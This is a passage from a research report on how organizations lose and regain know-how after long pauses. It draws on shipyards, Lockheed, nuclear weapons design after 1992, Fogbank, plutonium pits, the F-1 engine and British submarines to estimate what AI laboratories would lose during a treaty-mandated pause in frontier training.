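| 0.75 | Liberty ships, main 1990 estimate | 3% | 3.0 times | 8 |
| 0.85 | Liberty ships, slow end of Hidalgo's range | 14% | 1.9 times | 14 |
| 0.94 | Thompson's estimate according to Hidalgo, fast end | 48% | 1.3 times | 37 |
| 0.96 | TriStar | 61% | 1.2 times | 56 |
| 0.97 | Thompson's estimate according to Hidalgo, slow end | 69% | 1.1 times | 76 |

A company's ability falls by less than its experience does. A shipyard that loses 97% of its experience can still build ships, though each one takes about three times as many hours, which would be a disaster in wartime. Even after ten years at the TriStar rate, with less than 1% of the experience left, the formula gives a little under five times as many hours.

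In this formula, a yard that forgets quickly also relearns quickly. If it loses a quarter of its experience every month, nearly all of its skill at any time must come from the last few months of work, so a few months of work can restore it. A company that forgets slowly would recover more slowly from zero, but it would also take much longer to get anywhere near zero. Although the 1990 estimate sounds the most alarming, it therefore implies a fairly short delay after a restart, provided the factory goes straight back to its old output. The delay would be longer if output built up slowly or if nobody was left to train the new staff.

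These estimates are weak evidence about the effect of a ten-year gap. The formula treats ten years as 120 ordinary months in a row, each with the same loss. But neither the shipyards nor Lockheed stopped work completely during the periods studied, so they always had people on the job who knew how to do it.

### Where the know-how went, and what an AI laboratory would lose

Organizations lose some know-how when people leave. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separates the effect of staff turnover at ambulance companies from the effect of individuals losing skill through lack of practice. Both effects were sizable, and turnover's was about twice as large. If AI laboratories are similar, keeping staff employed during a pause would preserve more skill than sending them on refresher courses. Ambulance work is fairly standard, though, and a laboratory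 probably depends more on particular people.

Lockheed's reshuffling of workers shows that a company can lose know-how even when the people who have it stay. AI laboratories don't have the same seniority rules, but in a pause they would have good reason to move training staff to other work, such as serving existing models. The people who prepared the data, split the work among the chips and watched the loss curve might all still work there, but in different departments. Managers could reassemble these teams far more easily than they could bring back people who had left, as long as they knew who had done each job.

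**Lapsed routines.** A factory also relies on shared habits, such as who checks a part or whom to call when a delivery is late. Kleiner and his co-authors think experienced managers preserve many of these habits, which would explain the quick recovery after strikes. In an AI laboratory, many routines are programs. A script that saves a copy of the model every few hours, or restarts a run after a chip fails, will work as well after ten years on a disk as it does today, if someone can still get it running. This durability is the best reason to expect laboratories to forget more slowly than shipyards.

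But code preserves mistakes along with good practice. A team that inherited SmolLM3's original training code ten years later would get its random-seed bug without the habit of testing that exposed it. Code also doesn't record the decisions people make during a run, such as whether to ignore a jump in the loss.

**Equipment.** Some of what workers learn ends up in a plant's tools and layout. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car factory in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013). When the factory added a second shift, the new workers almost immediately had defect rates as low as the first shift's, so most of what the first shift had learned must by then have been built into the plant. In 2001, Thompson showed that investment in equipment explained a large part of the wartime shipyards' productivity gains that others had attributed to learning.

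The closest thing in AI is a working cluster, with its cabling, cooling and software adjusted over months of use. It would be a poor store of knowledge over a long pause. A shipyard's berths and cranes can last for decades, but cluster owners replace chips every few years and would have little reason to keep a cluster set up for training runs they weren't allowed to start.

A more basic difference is that all these factories made the same thing over and over, while an AI laboratory trains each frontier model once and then tries to build a better one. The studies measured how cheaply the factories made each copy, but a laboratory can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so repetition saves it little. After a pause, it would need to get one very large training run right, and hours per ship are only a rough guide to how that ability would fade.

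### Staff turnover at AI laboratories

If departures are the largest source of forgetting, turnover should give some idea of how exposed the laboratories are. The best figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. The last column converts this to a constant yearly rate.

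| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) describes the Anthropic figure as the retention rate for people hired over the last two years. That would be much less impressive, since some of them would have been there only a few months. TechRepublic's description is more specific and probably correct. Either way, the figures cover employees in general rather than those who train models, and they predate Meta's hiring campaign of summer 2025.

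A second figure from the same firm is hard to reconcile with these. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for every one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Anthropic's headcount has since grown about 2.7-fold a year. If the ratio had held for the whole staff during that growth, the number of people leaving each year would have roughly equalled the number employed at the start of that year, which doesn't fit with four in five staying two years. The ratio may cover a different period or count people differently, so the two-year figures are the better guide.

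Most importantly, people who leave a laboratory may stay in the field, and such moves don't reduce the total pool of expertise. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. More recent data from the British company Zeki Data, obtained by Fortune (2026), show OpenAI and Anthropic gaining staff while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta lose them, though Fortune gives no turnover rate.

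The laboratories have kept improving their models while losing between a tenth and a fifth of a group of recent hires each year. They can do this because they hire constantly, often from one another, and new people learn beside those who stayed. The same rate of departures would do much more harm in a pause. Without replacements, such a group would shrink to 33% of its original size after ten years at Anthropic, and to 11% at Meta. Those who left could not join rival laboratories, so many would have to find work outside AI.

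## Nuclear weapons design after testing stopped in 1992

The shipyards and Lockheed slowed down but kept building, while American nuclear weapons designers had to give up testing, the central part of their work. On 23 September 1992 the United States conducted Divider, its last nuclear test before a moratorium. Martz (2014), in *Without Testing*, calls testing the most important tool that designers had used for 50 years at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

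The laboratories stayed open, and the government kept paying them to maintain the existing weapons. An AI company would be in a similar position if a pause let it keep its staff, serve its old models and train small ones, but not start a frontier training run.

### The argument that people could uninvent the bomb

Most experts took it for granted that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons. Two sociologists disagreed: MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in an important but qualified sense it could happen. The article reappeared, lightly edited, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The argument goes like this:

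1. Designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. Designers get it by building and testing weapons alongside people who have done so before.
2. This tacit knowledge fades without practice, and it can die out if there is no new generation to learn it.
3. Documents can't bring it back, because they never contained it. Someone has to work it out again, which may be no easier than it was the first time.
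4. After a long enough break in design and production (they suggest two generations), a country could still make nuclear weapons, but it would have to reinvent them.

The first piece of evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated how many people the job would take. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It needed so many people for practical engineering, since most of the physics was known when they started.

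MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may have been missing only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, that they could have looked up or asked for. The historical record suggests they were missing more than that, but historians hadn't been trying to distinguish the two.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991. The designers said that explicit knowledge had not replaced tacit knowledge, even though they by then had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. One estimated that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it.

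Designers relied on judgement, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a program to trust and what would work. One tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had been through tests, and no design went into production without intensive review by others. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory in California, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test and that rejection had left men in tears.

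Designers also needed judgement after a design was finished. Parts got nicked or scratched in the factory, and testing or replacing every damaged part would have cost too much, so designers had to decide which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such cases a month for each type of weapon.

Many of the interviewees were fighting a ban on testing, which gave them an obvious reason to say that tacit knowledge was important. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* points out that tests were practically Livermore's product, because other sites manufactured the weapons. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim that their programs were enough.

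Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and Livermore's one public dissenter on testing, told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests if experienced designers used their judgement and factories remade old parts. He relied on judgement as much as his colleagues did, so his solution would also get weaker as experienced designers retired.

### Later bomb programmes

If explicit knowledge were enough, each country that built a bomb after 1945 should have found it much easier than the first. The later programmes knew that the bomb worked, and some had far more than that. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these dates and numbers:

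| Country | Start | First test | Years | People | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Many times the 70 its chief designer first asked for | A detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over 1,000 on weapons by early 1952, not counting industrial workers | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
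| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Over 750 in 1957 and about three times as many by 1959 | No known help with the design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Several hundred thousand, including people looking for uranium | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapons design |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Not known | Uncertain |

The staff numbers cover different kinds of work, so they can't be used to compare the countries' efficiency. The Soviet and British cases are the most informative because both countries set out to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, the Soviet designer who had asked for 70 people, later said that Fuchs's information hardly reduced the experimental work. The British had once planned to run their entire atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 people. They ended up changing the design and solved some problems only at the last moment.

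American officials said that Pakistan received a complete and proven design from China but still took several years to master part of it. One official said that having a design doesn't mean you can build it successfully on the first try.

Livermore itself had trouble when it opened in 1952, although its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed badly, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. Its first success came in March 1955. Part of the trouble was that Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures don't show that a careful copy of an existing design would have failed.

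The time each programme took is weak evidence, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. All the countries in the table had to produce their own uranium or plutonium as well as design a weapon, and they differed in funding and urgency. Britain's project also had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. However, every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked, which is evidence against the skill being very hard to acquire. Most later programmes also got from their first atomic test to their first hydrogen bomb test faster than the United States, which took seven years. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight.

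A more basic weakness is that these countries were learning to build a bomb for the first time. Their histories show how hard it is to acquire tacit knowledge from documents, but a country that had stopped designing bombs would start with its own records, and perhaps with some elderly designers to ask. The four to ten years that the foreign programmes took is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the delay for a country that had lost its skill but kept its industry and was willing to fund the work.

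### What the sociologists conceded

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons to expect that, even after a long break, people would not have to reinvent nuclear weapons entirely from scratch. People would know the task was possible, which would keep them from giving up too early or spending money on too many approaches at once. They could also learn relevant skills elsewhere, particularly in the nuclear power industry. And a country that wanted only a crude weapon might find a simpler route than any known programme took. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had mostly worked on sophisticated weapons that left little room for error, so their experience may not apply to basic ones.

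Iraq's experience suggests that buying modern equipment helps less than one would think, which weakens the case for it as a possible fourth reason. Iraq began its program in the mid-1970s, had plenty of money, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was practical. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced it to adopt a harder way of producing fissile material.

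### How many designers had tested a weapon

The number of fully experienced designers in the United States peaked at about 80 around 1976. One interviewee put the late-1980s total at about 50 "good designers", and another estimated 40 at Livermore and 30 at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the same people would have given much lower numbers for 1994.

The next official figure comes from Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, from 2007 to 2013. Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* reports that D'Agostino put the number of nuclear scientists with weapons-testing experience in the "mid- to low teens" and expected them all to retire from government work within about five years. If he was right, the last of them left by about 2018.

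These counts use slightly different definitions, because a scientist could have taken part in tests without being one of the 50 good designers. If we treat them as comparable and take D'Agostino's figure to mean 12 to 15 people, the group shrank by between 5% and 9% a year. At that rate, 7 to 12 people would have remained five years later, but D'Agostino expected none. Everyone in the group had started work by 1992, so they were aging together. A constant yearly loss, like the one in this report's simple formula, describes the early decline of such a group fairly well but underestimates how quickly the last members leave.

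The laboratories had about 25 years in which people who had tested weapons could work beside people who hadn't. That is long enough to train two successive groups of designers, even if each group needs ten years, but the new designers could not conduct nuclear tests themselves.

### Simulation, archives and mentors

The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which pays the laboratories to maintain the weapons using computer simulation, new experimental facilities and non-nuclear or very small nuclear experiments. Ritchie (2023) explains in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that one of the program's purposes was to stop expertise and tacit knowledge from fading. The program also gives people work to practise on. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the stockpile. An industry executive who used to work at NNSA told Exchange Monitor's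 *Morning Briefing* (2025) that this includes deciding whether there is a technical reason to conduct an underground test.

According to Gusterson (2005), the scientists who stayed regrouped around simulated tests and tried to train a new generation to maintain devices it could not test. Even a small change, such as replacing the glue in an ageing weapon, could frighten a design team, because nobody could be sure the weapon would still work. The scientists also had larger tasks, such as inventing experiments to learn about old weapons without exploding one, and converting old programs that modelled a weapon in only two dimensions.

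Physicists at the weapons laboratories also had to work out what test data from the 1950s and 1960s meant, after the records had spent decades in filing cabinets. The data were of little use until the physicists could reconstruct what the old instruments had been measuring. An AI laboratory that went back to its loss curves and training logs after thirty years might face the same problem.

Mentoring was already the normal way to learn. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes one of its containment scientists, who kept the products of explosions underground, as calling a predecessor named Brownlee a mentor to everyone who came after him. It became common for astrophysicists to join the containment group, because nuclear processes in stars resemble those in weapons. This supports the view that people can bring relevant skills from neighbouring fields. The laboratory is still working on how to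 pass on what its staff know, and has published a magazine issue on capturing, preserving and sharing knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

Designers can come to trust simulations too much when testing stops, as the laboratories learned during an earlier and much shorter pause. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Designers came to rely more on their programs, and some senior people left. Someone who lived through the pause told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the "young folks really believe [the programs] if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

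In that case, after three years without practice, designers were more confident than their ability justified, and only a real test revealed this. Today's programs are far better, and designers believe that they understand the old problem, but nobody has been able to check today's designers with a real test. In the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*, Kim Budil, Livermore's director, acknowledged the risk of overconfidence and said that her staff needed "technical humility". Scheber (2025) calls for more experimental work so that "inexperienced warhead designers and engineers" can develop judgement.

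After the Cold War the laboratories' budgets fell and the government let a highly skilled workforce dwindle, Time reports. Congress was worried and ordered several reviews in the 1990s, which Ritchie says found poor management, trouble filling senior positions and too few chances for staff to practise the full range of design and production skills. Funding has risen again more recently, and Los Alamos has grown by half since 2018, to nearly 18,000 people.

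In 2024 the laboratory directors wanted to get better at keeping the people they had just recruited, according to *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024). The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reported that the government and the nuclear power industry were both losing many specialists to retirement. Remaking some of the weapons' materials has also been difficult.

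### The skill of running a test

The government also tried, with less success, to keep the ability to test again. A 1993 presidential directive required the laboratories to be ready to conduct an underground test within two to three years of an order. They assigned staff, ran exercises at the Nevada site and kept a list of retired people to call on. In 2017 the Department of Energy reinterpreted the directive. Under the new reading, a simple test would take six to ten months if officials waived some of the usual procedures, a fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and a test to develop a new capability would take five years.

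Ritchie collects reasons to doubt these promises. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the timetable, because the test teams had broken up long ago, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who thought the testing process "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves, of the US Air Force, listed 15 specialities that a test requires, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and argued that the country no longer had the expertise to combine them.

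These are specialists' judgements, and people who want more money for test readiness have reason to describe it as poor. Events may yet show whether the promises can be kept. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Trump Orders Nuclear Weapons Testing for New Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) quotes President Trump's announcement on 30 October that he had told the Department of War to start testing. On the 2017 timetable, a fully instrumented test ordered that day would be ready between October 2027 and October 2028.

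### Loss or repair

Ritchie uses this history to ask how a country could disarm in a way that would be hard to reverse. He treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. In what he calls weak decline, production stops but the parts of the system remain, and a government can reassemble them fairly easily. In strong decline those parts decay because people have left, factories have closed and nobody sees a purpose for the weapons any more. He thinks the American complex was sliding from weak towards strong decline in the 1990s until the government stepped in.

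He concludes that a disarmed country would find it very difficult to stay ready to rearm quickly, because it would lose the will to pay for that readiness. He doesn't claim that anything could make disarmament permanent. A country determined to rebuild its weapons regardless of time and cost would probably succeed.

Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, whom Ritchie cites, see the same years as a period of repair. They argue that the laboratories have to keep maintaining and revising this kind of knowledge, which was never a fixed stock that drains away as people retire, and that after 1992 the laboratories did so by reorganising around modelling and simulation. If they are right, the retirement of the last person who had tested a weapon matters less than whether there is still a working group where newcomers learn from colleagues and argue over results.

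Their account fits what happened better than a simple loss of skill would, because the laboratories kept maintaining weapons as the veterans left. But it is hard to tell whether they have preserved the old skill or built a different one. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the same point about archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. The tools look right, but nobody can be certain that the archaeologists work the way Stone Age people did. The difference matters much more for weapons, because a designer whose judgement comes from simulations might be wrong about a real weapon without knowing it.

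The case provides little evidence about what happens when nobody maintains a skill, since these laboratories had a mission, a budget and a steady supply of recruits. The test crews came closest to being neglected. They had a directive, exercises and a list of retired people, but no regular work that used the whole skill, and after about 30 years specialists doubted that the crews could carry out a test on time. The designers had weapons to assess every year and kept at least a working version of their skill.

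In an AI pause, engineers who still trained small models would be more like the designers, and those who had run the largest clusters would be more like the test crews.

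## Fogbank, plutonium pits and the F-1 engine: working from old records

The weapons laboratories kept their designers working after 1992, so newcomers always had an experienced colleague to ask. Three other American programmes stopped for so long that most of the people who knew how to do the work had left. These programmes made a warhead material called Fogbank, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and the F-1 engine of the Saturn V moon rocket. Engineers who later took up the work had to start largely from old records and surviving hardware.

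### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in several American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it from 1975 until 1989. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the line. It kept only a pilot plant, which could make small amounts for tests.

In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency no longer knew how to make it. Staff had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production experience had retired or left.

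Managers recognised the danger from the start and planned three precautions, but carried out none of them properly:

- **A new plant, open by March 2005.** They thought two years would be enough to relearn the process before full production. The plant opened about a year late. Y-12 hadn't built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied.
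- **Practice in the pilot plant.** Engineers worked there from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After work resumed in 2004, they learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the material, but they did less than planned.
- **A substitute material.** NNSA dropped the idea in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment described assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong. But NNSA also had better reasons. Computer models couldn't yet show that a substitute would behave in the same way, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

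In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. NNSA made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, in an effort it called Code Blue, but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target date. In the meantime, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads.

Los Alamos explained the problem in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (linked from Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*). The old purification process had left behind an impurity that a later step depended on. The original workers had never documented, tested or controlled this effect. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the final product worse. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step, and monitored it.

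Better record-keeping in the 1980s would probably not have prevented this. The new team learned that the impurity mattered, but the original workers apparently didn't know this, so they couldn't have written it down, and a retired expert couldn't have supplied the answer either. The new team's failures also resembled some that the original scientists had noted, which suggests that nobody had ever fully understood the process.

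### Was it forgetting or bad management?

NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank, in a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, although it admitted that retirements had made these worse. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. NNSA had an obvious reason to say this, because it wanted Congress to trust it with the country's warheads.

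The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in a separate post that GAO's findings showed terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. GAO observed that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly.

The dates support that reading of the delay. The plant opened in about spring 2006, and NNSA reported that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years of operation, the time planners had allowed. If the plant had opened on time, NNSA might well have met its original date. But if the production line had never closed, NNSA wouldn't have needed those two years or a new plant.

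The overrun was modest for a nuclear weapons programme. GAO put it at $69 million, about 2.6% of NNSA's 2006 estimate of $2.7 billion for the whole refurbishment. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing the production problems and $23 million on a substitute, which it had taken up again in 2007. (Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the substitute twice.) The remaining $24 million, slightly more than it cost to fix the production problems, kept the factory that assembles the warheads on standby for a year. Part of that money went on maintaining its technicians' skills.

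NNSA avoided a similar problem with the B61 bomb by reusing old stock. It no longer made a plastic that the bomb needed, and it spent $11 million on an alternative that didn't work. It then recovered enough of the original plastic from bombs it was taking apart, helped by a large cut in the number it had to refurbish.

### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the American ones between 1952 and 1989, and its staff kept far better records than the makers of Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, data, welding procedures and technical illustrations in a vault in Denver.

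Even so, the United States has been slow to resume pit production. In 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported that the laboratory had made a limited number of pits good enough for use in weapons. Steady production did not follow. The first pit of the current programme, for a new warhead called the W87-1, came in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*.

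The official target is at least 80 pits a year. Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), which opposes the programme, gives a deadline of 2030, with 30 pits planned from Los Alamos and 50 from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, whose pit plant is still unfinished. Actual output is not public. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said his laboratory had exceeded all its objectives but would not give the exact number of pits.

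Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in testimony on the 2027 budget that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary*. He gave a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration, which would average 25 a year over a four-year term, less than a third of the target of 80. The laboratory could have exceeded its objectives and still be far from that target, since the objectives for a start-up period are presumably low.

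The plutonium pit case is weak evidence that even hundreds of boxes of records can't replace the people who wrote them, because much of the delay has to do with buildings and management. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that NNSA still hadn't produced the integrated master schedule for its plutonium work that GAO had recommended in 2020.

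New pits were also less urgent than the long gap suggests. Common Dreams reports that more than 15,000 old pits are in storage in Texas, and that a 2006 scientific review found they would last at least 100 years. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the programme addresses a problem that leading scientists believe doesn't exist. Both sources are critical of the programme, but if they are even partly right, the country could manage without new pits for decades. Recovering the skill therefore took at most the 35 years between Rocky Flats and the W87-1 pit, and probably far less.

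NNSA evidently doesn't expect new workers to learn pit production from documents. Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* describes a centre where they will practise on equipment without nuclear material while the real plant is being built.

The weapons laboratories had worried about lost skills since the end of the Cold War. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on their Knowledge Preservation Project, in which scientists wrote down what they knew about weapons for a secret archive. Scientists at Los Alamos feared that without the archive, the country would be unable to maintain its stockpile or restart production in 10 or 20 years. Thirty years later, the country has maintained its stockpile and begun to restart production. It is hard to say how much the archive helped, because people at the laboratories could also learn from each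 other.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, and NASA launched 65 of the engines between 1967 and 1973. The F-1's drawings survived, but they are an incomplete guide to the engines that flew, because the builders adjusted individual engines by hand and recorded many of the adjustments poorly. A popular story holds that NASA could not build the Saturn V again because it had lost or destroyed the rocket's plans, which The Space Review calls partly true but too simple.

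The drawings also leave out much of the reasoning behind the design. Early F-1s had unstable combustion, which sometimes destroyed them. Between 1959 and 1961, engineers set off small explosive charges in the running engine to see how it recovered, and tried one fuel injector after another until they found a design with which combustion steadied within a tenth of a second. Someone with the drawings could copy that injector, but to improve it safely they would also want to know which designs had failed and why.

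Rocketdyne, which made the F-1, was better placed to build the engine again than the story of the lost plans suggests. It kept some engines in storage and ran a programme to pass on knowledge of the F-1 to its own engineers. When NASA considered going back to the Moon some years after Apollo, the company studied what it would cost to return the F-1 to service and found that the cost would be high. The engine was not brought back because nobody wanted it enough to pay that much.

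Around 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama decided to study the hardware directly. One of their engines, number F-6049, was supposed to fly on Apollo 11, but NASA had removed it because of a fault, and it had spent years at the Smithsonian. They took an engine apart and refurbished its gas generator, a burner that drives the turbine for the fuel and oxygen pumps. *Blast from the Past* (2013) reports that they fired a gas generator for 20 seconds on 10 January.

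They completed 11 test firings that month, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*. One of the engineers, Nick Case, was 27, so the last F-1 had flown more than a decade before he was born. Day says in *A mighty thunderous silence* that NASA studied the engine largely to develop its younger engineers' design skills.

NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains that modern instruments also recorded test data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, in a digital form better suited to computer models. SpaceNews reported that Rocketdyne and the engineering company Dynetics then planned to make a new injector for the gas generator with modern methods, fire it on the same test stand and compare the results with the original's.

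Nobody went on to build a complete new F-1, so it is unknown whether the engineers could have built one or how long it would have taken. The gas generator produces about 30,000 pounds of thrust, only 2% of the whole engine's. Restoring an old part is also easier than making a new one, because the original builders have already done the difficult work.

### The cases side by side

| | Fogbank | Plutonium pits | F-1 engine |
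|---|---|---|---|
| Production gap | About 19 years (1989 to 2008) | 18 years to the limited restart, 35 to the first W87-1 pit | Never restarted; about 40 years from the last flight to the 2013 tests |
| What survived | A few records and a pilot plant | Hundreds of boxes of records, and thousands of pits | Drawings, complete engines and the manufacturer |
| What people had to rediscover | The role of an impurity, and which techniques affected quality | How to make pits at a different site with new staff | How the builders had adjusted each engine, and how its parts behaved in detail |
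| Time to recover | About 8 years from the start of the programme, 2 of them with the new plant running | Still below target in 2026 | Unknown for the whole engine |
| Veterans consulted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is missing important information. If we knew that NNSA had solved the Fogbank problem with help from ten retired workers, we would expect recovering lost expertise after fifty years to be harder than if we knew it had used none.

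The table also gives little support to the idea that better records mean a faster restart. Fogbank had the worst records, but it is the only one of the three whose makers fully resumed production. It also had a waiting customer and an agency prepared to make it a priority. Money and demand seem to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the records, though we can't be sure from three such different cases.

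### What an AI laboratory could save

Training code is a much better record than a welding procedure, because a computer can run the code exactly as written, while a procedure needs a welder who knows how to interpret it. A laboratory could also save the training data, every setting, and the loss at each step. At roughly four bytes of text per token, SmolLM3's 11 trillion training tokens come to about 44 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks.

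Records like these would have helped greatly with a problem like Fogbank's. A team reviving an old training program could repeat the first few thousand steps and compare its loss curve with the saved one. If the two differed by more than the usual small variations, the team would know something was wrong before spending much money. It could also repeat part of the training from a copy of the model saved partway through the run, and measure things the original engineers did not log. NASA did something similar when it put modern instruments on a 1960s gas generator, but it needed a surviving engine.

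However, the code only runs with the right chips and supporting software, and both keep changing. A training program depends on many other programs that other people maintain, including drivers written for particular chips. A laboratory can save a copy of all this software, but it will be of limited use once the last suitable chips have failed or been scrapped. After thirty years, engineers would almost certainly have to adapt the code to new machines.

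Adapting the code could cause the same kind of trouble that improving the purification caused for Fogbank. A new chip might round numbers differently, or a new version of a program might have a different default. The old settings may have worked only because of the old behaviour, without anyone noticing. Such a fault can go unrecorded in the logs, as SmolLM3's random-seed bug did. Short tests would catch many of these faults, but some appear only late in a run or only on thousands of chips, and a full comparison to find those would cost nearly as much as training the model again.

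Logs also leave out most of the reasons for people's decisions. Marin's team published its reasons, but companies keep much of this reasoning in internal messages, which they may delete or never let outsiders read.

The most useful precaution would be to test the archive while the experts are still available. A laboratory could give it to engineers who had never worked there, ask them to repeat an old run without help, and record every question they had to ask. Under the draft treaty, the laboratory could still run this test with small models during a pause.

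Fogbank gives some idea of what such small runs would miss. NNSA's engineers learned from the pilot plant which techniques affected quality, and they would have learned more if they had used it as planned. But the bad batches still surprised them in 2007, after the full-size plant had opened.

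## Submarines and reactors: rebuilding after a gap of ten to thirty years

With Fogbank and plutonium pits, engineers were trying to make something that people had made before. Submarines and nuclear power stations are closer to frontier models in that each new design differs from the last and thousands of people have to coordinate their work. Britain went almost 11 years without finishing a nuclear submarine. France, Finland and the United States went about 16, 30 and 35 years without starting a new reactor.

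When these countries built again, the projects discussed here ran years late and far over budget. The main reviews of the British and French projects list lost skill as one of several causes, but neither calculates how much it contributed.

### Astute

For decades, the first boat of each new class of British nuclear submarine came eight to ten years after the first of the previous class, according to a 2005 study for the Ministry of Defence by the American research organisation RAND. Designers could therefore move from one project to the next without having to find other work. After the Cold War ended, the ministry dropped an ambitious new design in favour of a cheaper one. HMS Astute, the first boat of that cheaper class, entered service in 2010, about 17 years after HMS Vanguard, the first of the previous class.

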